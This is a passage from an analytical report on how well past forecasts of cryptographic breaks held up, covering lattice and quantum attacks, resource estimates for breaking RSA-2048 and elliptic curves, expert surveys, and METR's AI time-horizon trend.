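Lattice attacks did have a measurable trend before 2026. Gupta and Rana (2026), in *GAUGE*, calculate that the work required for an attack fell by 9.79 bits a year over eight years. This matches the progress in the main search method from 2008 to 2016, which lowered the estimated security of an ML-KEM-768 key from 264 bits to 186. At that rate, the key would have had 88 bits of security by 2026. But the leading term in the formula stopped improving, and Gupta and Rana still used the 2016 value. As with factoring, a forecaster who extrapolated from the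 best years would have predicted a break far too early.

That trend concerned attacks on lattices in general. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make keys shorter and calculations faster. Cryptographers have worried for years that attackers might exploit those patterns. In 2014 researchers at a British intelligence agency reported abandoning Soliloquy, their own structured-lattice scheme, after finding a quantum attack on it. But the best practical attacks on the standards still did not use the structure.

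Two advances changed the theory in late 2026. The first began in October, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a long list of simple logical conditions, takes exponential time. Programmers can rewrite the search for a secret key as a 3-SAT problem, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm can lead to faster attacks. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) notes that researchers have used the refutation to attack structured lattices on ordinary computers in "slightly subexponential" time. The exponent grows a little more slowly than the key, which saves time only at very large sizes.

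The refutation also weakened some theoretical assurances. *Mind the Gap?* (Aggarwal, Gupta and Morolia, 2025) had used the hypothesis to show that several lattice problems are hard. *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems* (2026) explains that the proofs that lattice problems are at least as hard as certain other problems remain valid, but the minimum running times that researchers derived from the hypothesis are no longer supported. The standards did not depend on those minimums, which apply to harder versions of the problems than the ones used in encryption.

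The second advance was the quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November. It solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, the same class of running time that Joux and his colleagues achieved in 2013. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company used unreleased Claude models and shared drafts with cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication. CIRG, a group of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry, assessed the result on the day it was published.

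Such an algorithm can be a major advance and still be useless against today's keys. As an invented example, suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps for a lattice of size n, and the new one takes n^(20 log₂ n), which equals 2^(20 (log₂ n)²).

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 16,384 | 2^8,192 | 2^3,920 |

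The new attack wins only somewhere above 4,096. From then on, increasing the size adds much less security than designers had expected.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are at the top of the table because both build their lattices from components of size 256. CIRG estimates that the real algorithm would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations even for their smallest keys. The standards reach higher security levels by using more components of the same size, so even their strongest versions stay outside the range where the new algorithm has an advantage. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) therefore advises organisations that already use the standards to do nothing for now.

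The result can still reduce long-term confidence. Cryptographers had assumed that the structure gave an attacker no significant help, which is now known to be false for very large lattices. Someone might also improve the algorithm. If the 20 in the example fell to 2, the new attack would match the old one at size 256. CIRG considers improvements likely in the near future but does not know whether they will ever make real keys easier to break.

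Precedents differ on how quickly a theoretical advance becomes practical. In small-characteristic fields, researchers broke a system rated at 128 bits less than a year after the quasi-polynomial algorithm appeared. Mathematicians have known for decades of matrix multiplication methods that are faster in theory than the ones computers use, but most are still too slow to be useful at any realistic size. The 2013 algorithms were much closer to practical use from the start, since Joux was already setting records with them. Anthropic's algorithm also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. A practical break of ML-KEM within a year or two therefore looks unlikely, but the risk over 20 years is harder to dismiss than it was before November.

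NIST said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. This is still reasonable after the new result, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic curves with far fewer operations. CIRG also supports continuing the migration, but recommends choosing the highest security level each system can handle and standardising more schemes based on different mathematics.

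Forecasters also have to deal with claims that turn out to be wrong. On 10 April 2024, Chen announced in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in any lattice. It would not quite have broken the main lattice schemes, but Aaronson wrote in *That IACR preprint* that a correct result would leave them in a "precarious position". Eight days later, two researchers independently found an error in one step. Chen could not repair it and withdrew the claim.

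A similar alarm in August 2026 also ended quickly. Daniel Simon announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices, and by 15 August three other researchers had proved that it could not work, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026). Anyone who had rewritten a migration plan on the day of either announcement would have had to undo the changes within weeks. Attacks are much easier to judge when they can be run. Others could test the HAWK attack by running its code, while two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the AES result was correct.

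### Do older schemes fail less often?

Bernstein's figures support the common advice to prefer schemes that have survived years of scrutiny. About 30% of the submissions failed in the first 13 months. Of those that survived, 25% failed over the next five years or so, which is about 6% a year, roughly a fifth of the earlier annual rate. Even 6% a year is high for a scheme that has to last, because at that rate about 45% would fail within a decade.

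The individual cases are less reassuring, because age alone was not enough to prevent a break. Rainbow was 17 years old when Beullens broke it, and SIKE's underlying design was 11 when SIKE was broken. The best attack on small-characteristic fields had kept the same basic running time for 29 years before a faster one was found.

The amount of expert attention probably matters more. By late 2023, ten of the 28 submissions that NIST selected after round one had failed, compared with two of the 20 unbroken submissions it passed over. Cryptanalysts had more reason to study the selected schemes, so some of the others may have survived because few people looked at them closely.

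In Anthropic's tests, Mythos made only a small improvement against AES, perhaps the most studied cipher in the world. It did much better against LEA, a less studied cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of LEA's 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of messages, and Mythos found one that needs fewer than 2^30 messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

A scheme's exposure to unexpected attacks also depends on the kind of mathematics it uses. Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, argues that public-key schemes are more exposed than ciphers such as AES because they have more mathematical structure for an attacker to exploit. Two days before Anthropic published its lattice algorithm, he wrote that he saw no reason why lattices should be immune to new discoveries. SIKE, Rainbow, HAWK and the small-characteristic fields fit his argument, but MD5 and SHA-1 were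 broken despite having little algebraic structure.

AI makes a scheme's age a less reliable guide to its security. Twenty years of scrutiny used to mean 20 years of work by a small number of specialists, and Mythos needed only 60 hours to find what two years of review had missed in HAWK. *What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that cryptographers must keep reassessing the confidence they gained from past work as the tools improve. Confidence could also rise if strong models attack a scheme for months and make little progress, as has happened so far with full AES. That is a better reason to trust a scheme than its age alone.

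### Do theoretical attacks give years of notice?

| Scheme | Public warning | Practical break | Notice | Cost before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | Collision in a component, 1996 | 2004 | 8 years | 2^64 to about 2^39 steps |
| SHA-1 | Theoretical attack, 2005 | 2017 | 12 years | 2^80 to 2^69 steps in 2005 |
| Small-characteristic system rated at 128 bits | Faster algorithm, February 2013 | Early 2014 | About a year | 2^128 steps to about six core-years |
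| Rainbow | Improved attack, October 2020 | February 2022 | 16 months | At least 2^128 steps to 53 hours on a laptop |
| SIKE | Attack on altered versions, 2017 | July 2022 | None for SIKE itself | At least 2^128 steps to about an hour |
| HAWK-256 (challenge version) | Theorem about a missing symmetry, 2025 | July 2026 | About a year | 2^64 to 2^38 steps |

Theoretical attacks gave years of notice for the two hash functions in the table but for none of the public-key schemes. Bernstein's larger sample is also evidence against expecting such notice. Of the 12 submissions that failed after round one, half had a demonstrated attack, not just an estimate of the computation an attack would take.

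The difference probably comes from how the schemes fail. An attack on a hash function is usually an organised search. Cryptanalysts reduce the computation it needs by a few bits at a time, and a model of that computation can track their progress. A public-key scheme depends on hidden structure that only the key's owner is supposed to be able to use. Once an attacker finds a way to use that structure too, breaking the scheme can go from impossible to trivial in one paper. HAWK lies in between, because the attack removed about half its bits of security.

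The table also covers only public notice. Flame's makers had their own version of the MD5 attack, and the NSA replaced SHA-0 three years before academics published a weakness that justified replacing it. AI companies now have private notice too. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, a month before the public learned of it, and Anthropic and OpenAI are still withholding the details of the weaknesses they announced in December.

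Some defences work even when an attack comes without warning. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE in web connections in 2019, they combined it with an established elliptic-curve method, so when SIKE was broken three years later, nobody with an ordinary computer could use the break to decrypt the recorded traffic. CIRG recommends similar combinations of schemes based on different mathematics, although the elliptic-curve part will protect users only until someone builds a large quantum computer.

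## Predictions of when a quantum computer will break RSA

No quantum computer is publicly known to be able to break RSA-2048, so we can't yet score forecasts of that event as we can Brent's. But some of their shorter deadlines have passed. We can also compare three ways of forecasting it: asking experts, extrapolating the growth of quantum hardware, and calculating how large a machine the attack would need.

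### Mosca's odds

In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) gave the best-known expert estimate of when a quantum computer will break RSA-2048. He put the chance at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. The first date has essentially passed, and nobody has publicly broken RSA-2048 with a quantum computer.

The absence of a break is very weak evidence about Mosca's judgement. Suppose a more sceptical forecaster had put the chance of a break by 2026 at 1%. Mosca gave the actual outcome, no break, a probability of 6/7, or about 0.857, and the sceptic gave it 0.99. The ratio is about 0.87, so the odds in favour of Mosca's view over the sceptic's should fall by only 13%. Someone who found the two equally credible in 2015 should now favour the sceptic by 54% to 46%. It would take 16 independent misses of this kind to make the sceptic ten times as credible as Mosca.

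The 2031 deadline will be a harder test. If nobody breaks RSA-2048 by 2026, Mosca's two figures imply a 42% chance (5/12) of a break in the following five years. If nobody has broken it by 2031 either, a sceptic who gave a 5% chance of a break between 2015 and 2031 will have assigned almost twice as much probability to that outcome as Mosca did.

Bernstein (2026) recalled that in 2023 he had allowed for secrecy by estimating a 50% chance of a secret machine by 2029 and a 50% chance of a public one by 2032. Only the estimate for a public machine can be scored with any confidence.

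### The Global Risk Institute surveys

Since November 2019 the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body for the financial industry, has published regular surveys of quantum computing experts. Mosca and Marco Piani, who write the reports, ask the experts how likely it is that within a given period, ranging from five to 30 years, someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours.

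Twenty-six experts answered the survey for Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the latest edition, dated March 2026. On average, they put the chance of a quantum computer able to break RSA at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15. Each expert picked a range of probabilities, so the lower figures average the bottoms of those ranges and the higher figures average the tops. Marin Ivezic, a quantum-security consultant, gives enough detail in *Record Predictions, But Can the Survey Keep Up?* (2026) to reconstruct the ten-year answers.

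| Chance within ten years | Experts |
|---|---|
| Under 5% | 7 |
| 5% to 30% | 6 |
| 30% to 70% | 7 |
| 70% to 95% | 4 |
| 95% to 99% | 1 |
| Over 99% | 1 |

The tops of these ranges average about 49% and the bottoms about 28%. The 21-point gap reflects the width of the ranges offered as answers and greatly understates how much the experts disagreed. Seven thought the event very unlikely, and two thought it nearly certain.

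Respondents' estimates of the chance that this will happen within ten years have risen quickly. The average upper end of their ranges was 31% in 2023 and 34% in 2024 (Mosca and Piani, 2024, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*), then rose to 49% a year later. The average lower end rose from 19% to 28% in that last year. But the number of respondents fell from 37 in 2023 to 32 and then 26, and Ivezic warns that a few people choosing a different range can move the averages noticeably.

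That can explain small movements, but not this one. If one of 26 experts moves from the 5–30% box to the 30–70% box, the higher average rises by about 1.5 points, so a 15-point jump would take about ten such moves. The smaller panel doesn't fully explain it either. In 2024, ten of 32 experts put the chance at about 50% or more. If six of the others had dropped out and nothing else had changed, the proportion would have risen to 38%, but it reached 50%. Some experts must have become more optimistic, or the panel must have gained new members who already were.

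Over a longer period, however, the share of experts who expect a quantum computer able to break RSA-2048 within roughly a decade has hardly changed. In the 2019 survey, 22.7% thought it likely by 2030. In the latest survey, six of 26 (23%) gave it a chance above 70% within ten years, or by about 2036, which is six years later than the date in the 2019 survey.

Experts' confidence also dipped between 2019 and the latest survey. In 2019, half of them thought a break likely by 2035. *Predicting 2037* reports that in 2022 only 11 of 40 put the chance of a break within 15 years above 70%. In the latest survey, 15 of 26 did. Mosca and Piani attribute the dip to tighter venture capital and interrupted research around the time of the pandemic.

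The first survey's five-year window closed in November 2024. The window of the second, which *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2020* presents as an update of the first, has also closed. No quantum computer able to break RSA was made public in either window. As with Mosca's odds, this is weak evidence about the forecasts' accuracy. The higher five-year averages were 11% in 2023 and 14% in 2024, and those windows stay open until about the end of 2028 and 2029.

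Mosca and Piani have a commercial interest in early dates. They declare at the front of the full 2024 report that Mosca is chief executive of evolutionQ, which employs Piani and sells products that protect against quantum attacks. Many respondents work on quantum computers, and Mattsson objected in *$2050 that no quantum computer will break RSA2048 before 2050. Any takers?* (2023) that people tend to be too optimistic about their own work. He offered his bet on a public mailing list for cryptographers, and Bernstein accepted within hours.

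The panel may also be biased in the opposite direction. Ivezic points out that it included nobody based in China and few people from companies building error-corrected machines or from laboratories doing secret research. Most of the 22 respondents who answered a question about secret projects thought such work could shift the timeline by two years or more.

### Extrapolating the hardware

A forecaster can extrapolate the past growth of quantum computers, as Brent did with factoring records, instead of relying on opinion. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, collected 52 reports of quantum computers built between 2003 and the first half of 2020. Their main forecast used the 39 data points on superconducting machines, then the leading design.

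They tracked the number of physical qubits, the noisy hardware units that hold quantum information, and the error rate when two of them interact. Both matter because breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of operations, and a good physical qubit fails about once in a thousand operations. Engineers therefore combine many physical qubits into each error-corrected unit, called a logical qubit, and constantly check the physical qubits for errors.

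Sevilla and Riedel combined the two quantities with a formula for the number of physical qubits needed per logical qubit:

[4 log(√10 × p / 10^−18) / log(0.01 / p) + 1]².

Here p is the physical error rate, 10^−18 is the error rate they allowed for a logical qubit, and 0.01 is the threshold above which error correction stops working. If p is 0.001, the logarithms are 15.5 and 1, so the formula gives 63², or 3,969, physical qubits per logical qubit. They assumed that breaking RSA-2048 would take about 4,100 logical qubits, which comes to roughly 16 million physical qubits at that error rate.

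They then fitted an exponential trend to the record values of each quantity and repeated the calculation 1,000 times on randomly resampled data. The median date for breaking RSA-2048 was early 2050, with a 90% range from mid-2039 to mid-2058. Their headline result, a chance of less than 5% before 2039, comes from this range. They considered the model optimistic because it assumed that both trends would continue and that one machine could achieve the record values of both quantities.

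Their test on past data found one of ten outcomes outside the 90% ranges, as expected from a well-calibrated model, but it only covered forecasts a few years ahead. Like Brent's line, the forecast also depended heavily on the starting date of the data. When they used only data from 2014 onwards, the early end of the range became much earlier.

Quantum computers have since grown, but not steadily. Google's Sycamore, which Sevilla and Riedel used to illustrate the state of the art, had 53 qubits. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) lists the largest machines in June 2026 as IBM's Condor, with 1,121 qubits, and Atom Computing's array of 1,180 atoms. The companies announced both in late 2023, so the size record barely changed for more than two years. Some of the most important progress during that time was in reducing errors on smaller machines.

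Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has only 105 qubits. It stored a logical qubit for more than twice as long as its best physical qubit lasted, and the logical qubit was better protected when Google built it from more physical qubits. Sevilla and Riedel also forecast a less than 5% chance that a proof of concept for error-corrected computing would arrive before 2026. If Willow counts, the proof of concept arrived earlier than they thought likely, which complicates the scoring of that forecast.

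By the forecast's formula, however, the milestone was one full logical qubit with an error rate of 10^−18, which takes about 4,000 physical qubits at a 0.1% error rate. Willow reaches less than 3% of that, and it only stored its logical qubit and did not compute with it. Under that definition, Willow does not contradict the forecast, which gave early 2030 as the median date for the milestone.

Other designs have produced more logical qubits. Gershteyn and Alber report 48 on Quantinuum's Helios and up to 96 on a machine built by Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. Both use far fewer physical qubits per logical qubit, so their error rates are far too high to factor a 2,048-bit key.

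### How many qubits the attack needs

Sevilla and Riedel let the hardware improve but kept the size of the attack fixed. Bernstein has called this a common mistake, and the falling estimates of that size support him. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, researchers in 2012 thought that breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits. By 2019 Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå had reduced the estimate to 20 million. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) reduced it to less than a million.

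Two estimates from 2026 are lower still. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) came from the Australian company Iceberg Quantum in February. Londe and colleagues, mostly at the French company Alice & Bob, followed in October with *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026).

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Runtime | Assumed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | About 1 billion | About a day | Grid of qubits, 0.1% errors |
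| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Same |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | 0.1% errors, longer-range connections |
| Londe, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with no bit-flips |

The first three estimates assume similar hardware, so the differences between them reflect progress in algorithms and error correction alone. The number of qubits required fell a thousandfold in 13 years, halving about every 16 months. The pace was fairly steady. Extending the trend from 2012 to 2019 would have predicted about 700,000 qubits for 2025, compared with the 897,864 that Gidney calculated before rounding up.

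Much of Gidney's reduction in qubits came from changing how the computer does arithmetic. Earlier methods held whole 2,048-bit numbers in logical qubits. His version, based on a 2024 algorithm by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, works with their remainders after division by small primes of about 21 bits. It handles one prime at a time and adds each result to a short running total. The total is approximate, but accurate enough to reveal the period needed for Shor's algorithm. This reduces the number of logical qubits needed from more than 6,000 to about 1,400.

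Most of those qubits are idle at any moment, so Gidney also packed the idle ones more tightly. The 1,280 idle logical qubits use 430 physical qubits each, or 550,400. Another 131 active ones use 1,352 each, or 177,112. The remaining 170,352 physical qubits provide space for operations and for preparing the special quantum states that some operations need. One run takes about 12 hours, and an attacker should expect to need about nine runs, or about five days.

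Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the assumptions about hardware. Webster and colleagues changed those assumptions and got below 100,000. In the error-correcting code that Gidney used, each qubit interacts only with its neighbours. Webster and colleagues used a code that packs many logical qubits into one block but needs connections between qubits that are farther apart, which are harder to build on a chip.

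The 100,000 figure also depends on fast hardware that completes a round of error checks every microsecond. Machines based on atoms or ions can connect distant qubits more easily but are much slower. At one round per millisecond, Webster and colleagues' design would need 9.5 million physical qubits to finish within a month at a 0.1% error rate, or 2.7 million at a 0.01% error rate.

Alice & Bob based its estimate on cat qubits, the type it builds, which suppress one of the two main types of error. An ordinary qubit can suffer a bit-flip, which swaps 0 and 1, or a phase-flip, which disturbs the relationship between them. Londe's figure assumes that bit-flips happen so rarely, about once every 100 years, that error correction has to deal only with phase-flips. If a bit-flip happened about once an hour, the requirement would double to about 45,000 qubits.

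All these estimates assume machines that work as designed. Ivezic (2026), in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*, points out that Gidney assumed a perfect grid, while real chips contain defective qubits that the error correction has to work around. The 20-fold reduction from 20 million qubits to Gidney's figure holds under its stated assumptions, but much of the further reduction to 23,000 shifts the difficulty from the number of qubits to their quality and connections. The almost thousandfold drop may therefore lead newspaper readers to overestimate how much easier the attack has become.

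The falling requirement can also undermine a forecast that was reasonable at the time. *Assessing the Benefits and Risks of Quantum Computers* (Scholten, Williams et al., 2024) reviewed the machines that companies planned to build and concluded that they would not be useful for breaking cryptography, given what researchers then knew about the attack. Within 15 months, Gidney had lowered the requirement.

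### Elliptic curves may fall first

In early 2026, Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reported an estimate from the California company Oratomic that its neutral-atom design would need 10,000 physical qubits to break elliptic-curve keys. This estimate belongs in a separate series from the falling RSA-2048 estimates that precede it in the article, because elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength and Shor's algorithm needs fewer operations to break them.

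Google researchers and their co-authors estimated in 2026 that breaking the 256-bit curve used by Bitcoin would take 70 to 90 million of the most resource-intensive operations, according to Gershteyn and Alber. Gidney's attack on RSA-2048 takes 6.5 billion. The 2026 estimate was under 500,000 physical qubits on hardware much like Gidney's, about half his figure for RSA. On Alice & Bob's cat qubits, breaking the curve would take at most 30,000 qubits and one hour, while breaking RSA would take three days.

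The Global Risk Institute's survey covers only RSA-2048, so a machine could break the elliptic-curve keys that protect much of the internet while every forecast in the survey was still scored as unfulfilled. A slow machine might also break an RSA key in a month, as in Webster and colleagues' design, which would exceed the survey's 24-hour limit.

### Optimistic dates that have passed

Some public warnings have already proved too early. In May 2018 Arvind Krishna, then head of IBM's research division, warned that quantum computers might break the strongest encryption in little more than five years. In February 2023 Tilo Kunz, an executive at the Canadian security company Quantum Defen5e, told US defence officials that it could happen as soon as 2025, according to a Reuters report later that year. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in January 2020 that it would happen in five to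 ten years, a range that began in January 2025 and ends in January 2030.

Krishna and Kunz said only that a break could happen, so the missed dates don't strictly prove them wrong. That is a good reason to ask for probabilities, because "could come by 2025" might mean a 1% chance or a 50% chance, and people deciding whether to replace their cryptography need to know which.

In December 2022, a group of Chinese researchers argued that a quantum computer with 372 qubits could break RSA-2048. IBM had already announced a larger one. The group had combined a quantum routine with an older factoring method based on lattices, but had not shown that the combination would factor large numbers faster than an ordinary computer. Aaronson quickly dismissed the claim for that reason. Machines with three times the required number of qubits appeared within a year, and nobody has used the method to break a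 key of any practical length.

### The argument from small numbers

Sceptics can also point to how small the numbers factored by quantum computers have been so far. A team at IBM used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001, and about 25 years later *Is RSA broken?* still gives the record as 21, a result that is disputed. A forecaster who extrapolated from these results as Brent did from the classical records would never expect a quantum computer to break RSA-2048.

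The dispute over factoring 21 concerns how much the experimenters already knew. Suppose they run Shor's algorithm on the powers of 8. The square of 8 is 64, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 21, so the period is only 2 and the circuit can be tiny. The numbers on either side of 8 then give the factors, since 7 divides 21 and 9 shares the factor 3 with it. For a product of two large primes, only two starting numbers, or bases, have a period of 2 and give the factors this way, and finding one of them is as hard as factoring the number. An experimenter who picks such a base because they know the factors has not shown that the machine can find them.

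Claims to have factored much larger numbers usually depend on similar shortcuts or on other algorithms that nobody expects to work on real keys. In 2025 Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus illustrated this by reproducing published quantum factoring records with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog.

The criticism of these demonstrations is sound, but the demonstrations are a poor measure of progress towards breaking RSA. At an error rate of 0.1% per operation, a calculation with 1,000 operations has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error. With 10,000 operations, the chance is about one in 22,000. The arithmetic for factoring 15 is unusually simple, and numbers only slightly larger require long calculations. Until error correction works, better qubits therefore barely increase the size of number that a machine can factor.

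After that, the public record for the largest number factored by a quantum computer could rise very quickly, perhaps from two digits to hundreds within a few years. Gidney estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key takes 742 logical qubits and 1.1 billion Toffoli gates (the most resource-intensive operations), while a 2,048-bit key takes 1,399 logical qubits and 6.5 billion gates. A machine that could factor the smaller key would therefore need to be only about twice as large, and run about six times as long, to factor the larger one.

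If supporters of an early date don't count small factorisations as evidence against it, they need to say what would count. Otherwise they could explain away the lack of progress indefinitely.

### Why the forecasts differ by more than a decade

In June 2026, Gershteyn and Alber compared the two main types of forecast. The surveys centred on 2038 to 2040, while their own model, based on trends in hardware and in the size of the attack, centred on about 2052. They work in biomedicine and AI, not quantum hardware, but they publish their assumptions, so others can see why the forecasts differ.

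A simplified calculation shows how wide the possibilities are. It starts from 1,121 qubits in mid-2026 and assumes that the number doubles every one to 2.5 years, which is their range for hardware growth.

| Qubits needed | Year reached if the number doubles every year | Year reached if it doubles every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2032 | 2042 |
| 1 million | 2036 | 2050 |

A machine with enough qubits also needs error correction that works at that scale, so Gershteyn and Alber add a delay of two to 12 years for achieving it. With the delay, the possible dates run from 2034 to 2062. The survey average falls in the earlier part of this range and the model's centre in the later part, so the gap between them mainly reflects different expectations about how fast qubit counts will grow and how long the delay will last.

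The model also assumes that the number of physical qubits needed for the attack will halve only every four to 20 years, compared with every 16 months between 2012 and 2025. That probably makes its central date too late. But the old pace can't continue past about 2037 unless the algorithm also comes to need fewer logical qubits. Gidney's attack uses about 640 physical qubits for every logical qubit, and by then the ratio would fall below one, which is impossible.

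Experts may give earlier dates because they expect breakthroughs that extrapolating past trends would miss. They answered the latest survey before the 2026 estimates appeared, so they may give even earlier dates in the next one. But they may also underestimate how long the engineering will take. Mattsson also doubted that investors would keep paying for machines with no profitable use, and in 2023 expected the industry to shrink drastically. Investment in start-ups did slow that year, but Mosca and Piani reported that public funding remained strong.

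A third approach extrapolates from the targets that companies set themselves. *Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* (Mejia, Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this and lets users replace any target they find too ambitious. The paper also cites models that predict RSA-2048 will be broken between the late 2030s and the mid-2040s, which partly fills the gap between the surveys and Gershteyn and Alber's model. Company targets are promises to customers and investors, so extrapolating from them gives weaker evidence than extrapolating from existing machines.

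Gershteyn and Alber gave the surveys and their model equal weight and got about a one-in-six chance that a quantum computer will break RSA by 2035, rising to 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. The 2035 estimate ranges from 8% to 24% depending on the weights, and they admit they had no principled reason for choosing equal ones.

### Milestones that would settle more

Another few years without a broken key will do little to decide between these forecasts, but intermediate results could. The simplest is the number of qubits in the largest machine, which should reach about 18,000 by mid-2030 if it doubles every year, but only about 3,400 if it doubles every 2.5 years. A result near either figure would be much stronger evidence than the missed 2026 date, provided the qubits were good enough for error correction.

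The quality of qubits has to be tested separately from their number. Gidney's attack requires active logical qubits that fail about once in 10^15 rounds of error checks. Each is made from 1,352 physical qubits, slightly more than Condor has. Building a single logical qubit of this size, with errors falling as fast as theory predicts, would remove one of the main reasons to expect a long delay. Computing with information is harder than storing it, so the next step would be a machine that performs millions of operations on dozens of such qubits. The lowest estimates would also require engineers to demonstrate either the longer-range connections that Webster and colleagues assume or cat qubits that go an hour or more without a bit-flip while keeping phase-flips rare.

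Londe and colleagues propose solving a 512-bit discrete logarithm problem as a milestone closer to the real attack. On their design, this would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes. The result would be hard to fake because anyone could check the answer, and producing it would use nearly all the parts needed to break RSA.

It would also come late, because RSA-2048 needs only 3.4 times as many qubits on the same design. At the growth rates above, hardware would close that gap in about two to four years. An organisation that waited for this result before replacing its cryptography would have much less time than the 10 to 20 years such changes have usually taken. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports retiring vulnerable systems after that date because he prefers security not to depend on "progress being slow".

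## Forecasts of AI capability from trends and computing power

Brent's trend line for factoring records held for nine years before it failed. AI forecasts can be checked much sooner. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published the best-known trend in AI capability in March 2025, and by November 2026 the models had clearly exceeded it.

### METR's time horizon

Most AI benchmarks report the percentage of questions a model gets right, which is hard to relate to what the model could do for an employer or an attacker. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) instead grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

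The researchers collected 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30. Professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and the researchers rated each task by the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks, they had to estimate the time themselves. Each model then tried every task about eight times.

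For each model, they fitted a curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs and h is the model's horizon, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. For o3, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025, h was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If o3's was five times shorter, its curve gives an 80% chance on a 22-minute task and a 20% chance on a nine-hour one.

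A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, not the model's success rate on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which always solved around a third of the tasks of about its own horizon, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days) between GPT-2 in 2019, which had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 in 2025. Extending this trend, Kwa and colleagues expected a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from o3's horizon of 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about 6.5 doublings, or 3.7 years at 207 days each, which gives the end of 2028. The later dates in the range allow for uncertainty about the trend's slope and starting level.

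### How the measurements changed

A model's time horizon depends on the tasks and the curve used to estimate it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a revised set of 228 tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones made the trend steeper.

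| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The revision also raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of them, so the top of the scale rested mostly on guesses about how long the work would take.

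Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) calculated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Results on very easy tasks strongly affect the curve's slope, and therefore the estimate for tasks that take a day. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refitted METR's public data and found a different statistical model that predicted success better overall.

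The bigger problem was that the models could do nearly all the test tasks, which made the measurements too imprecise to use just as the abilities they tracked were becoming more dangerous. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the revised set of tasks as nearly saturated. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

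METR responded with longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives the updated results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

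### Scoring the extrapolations

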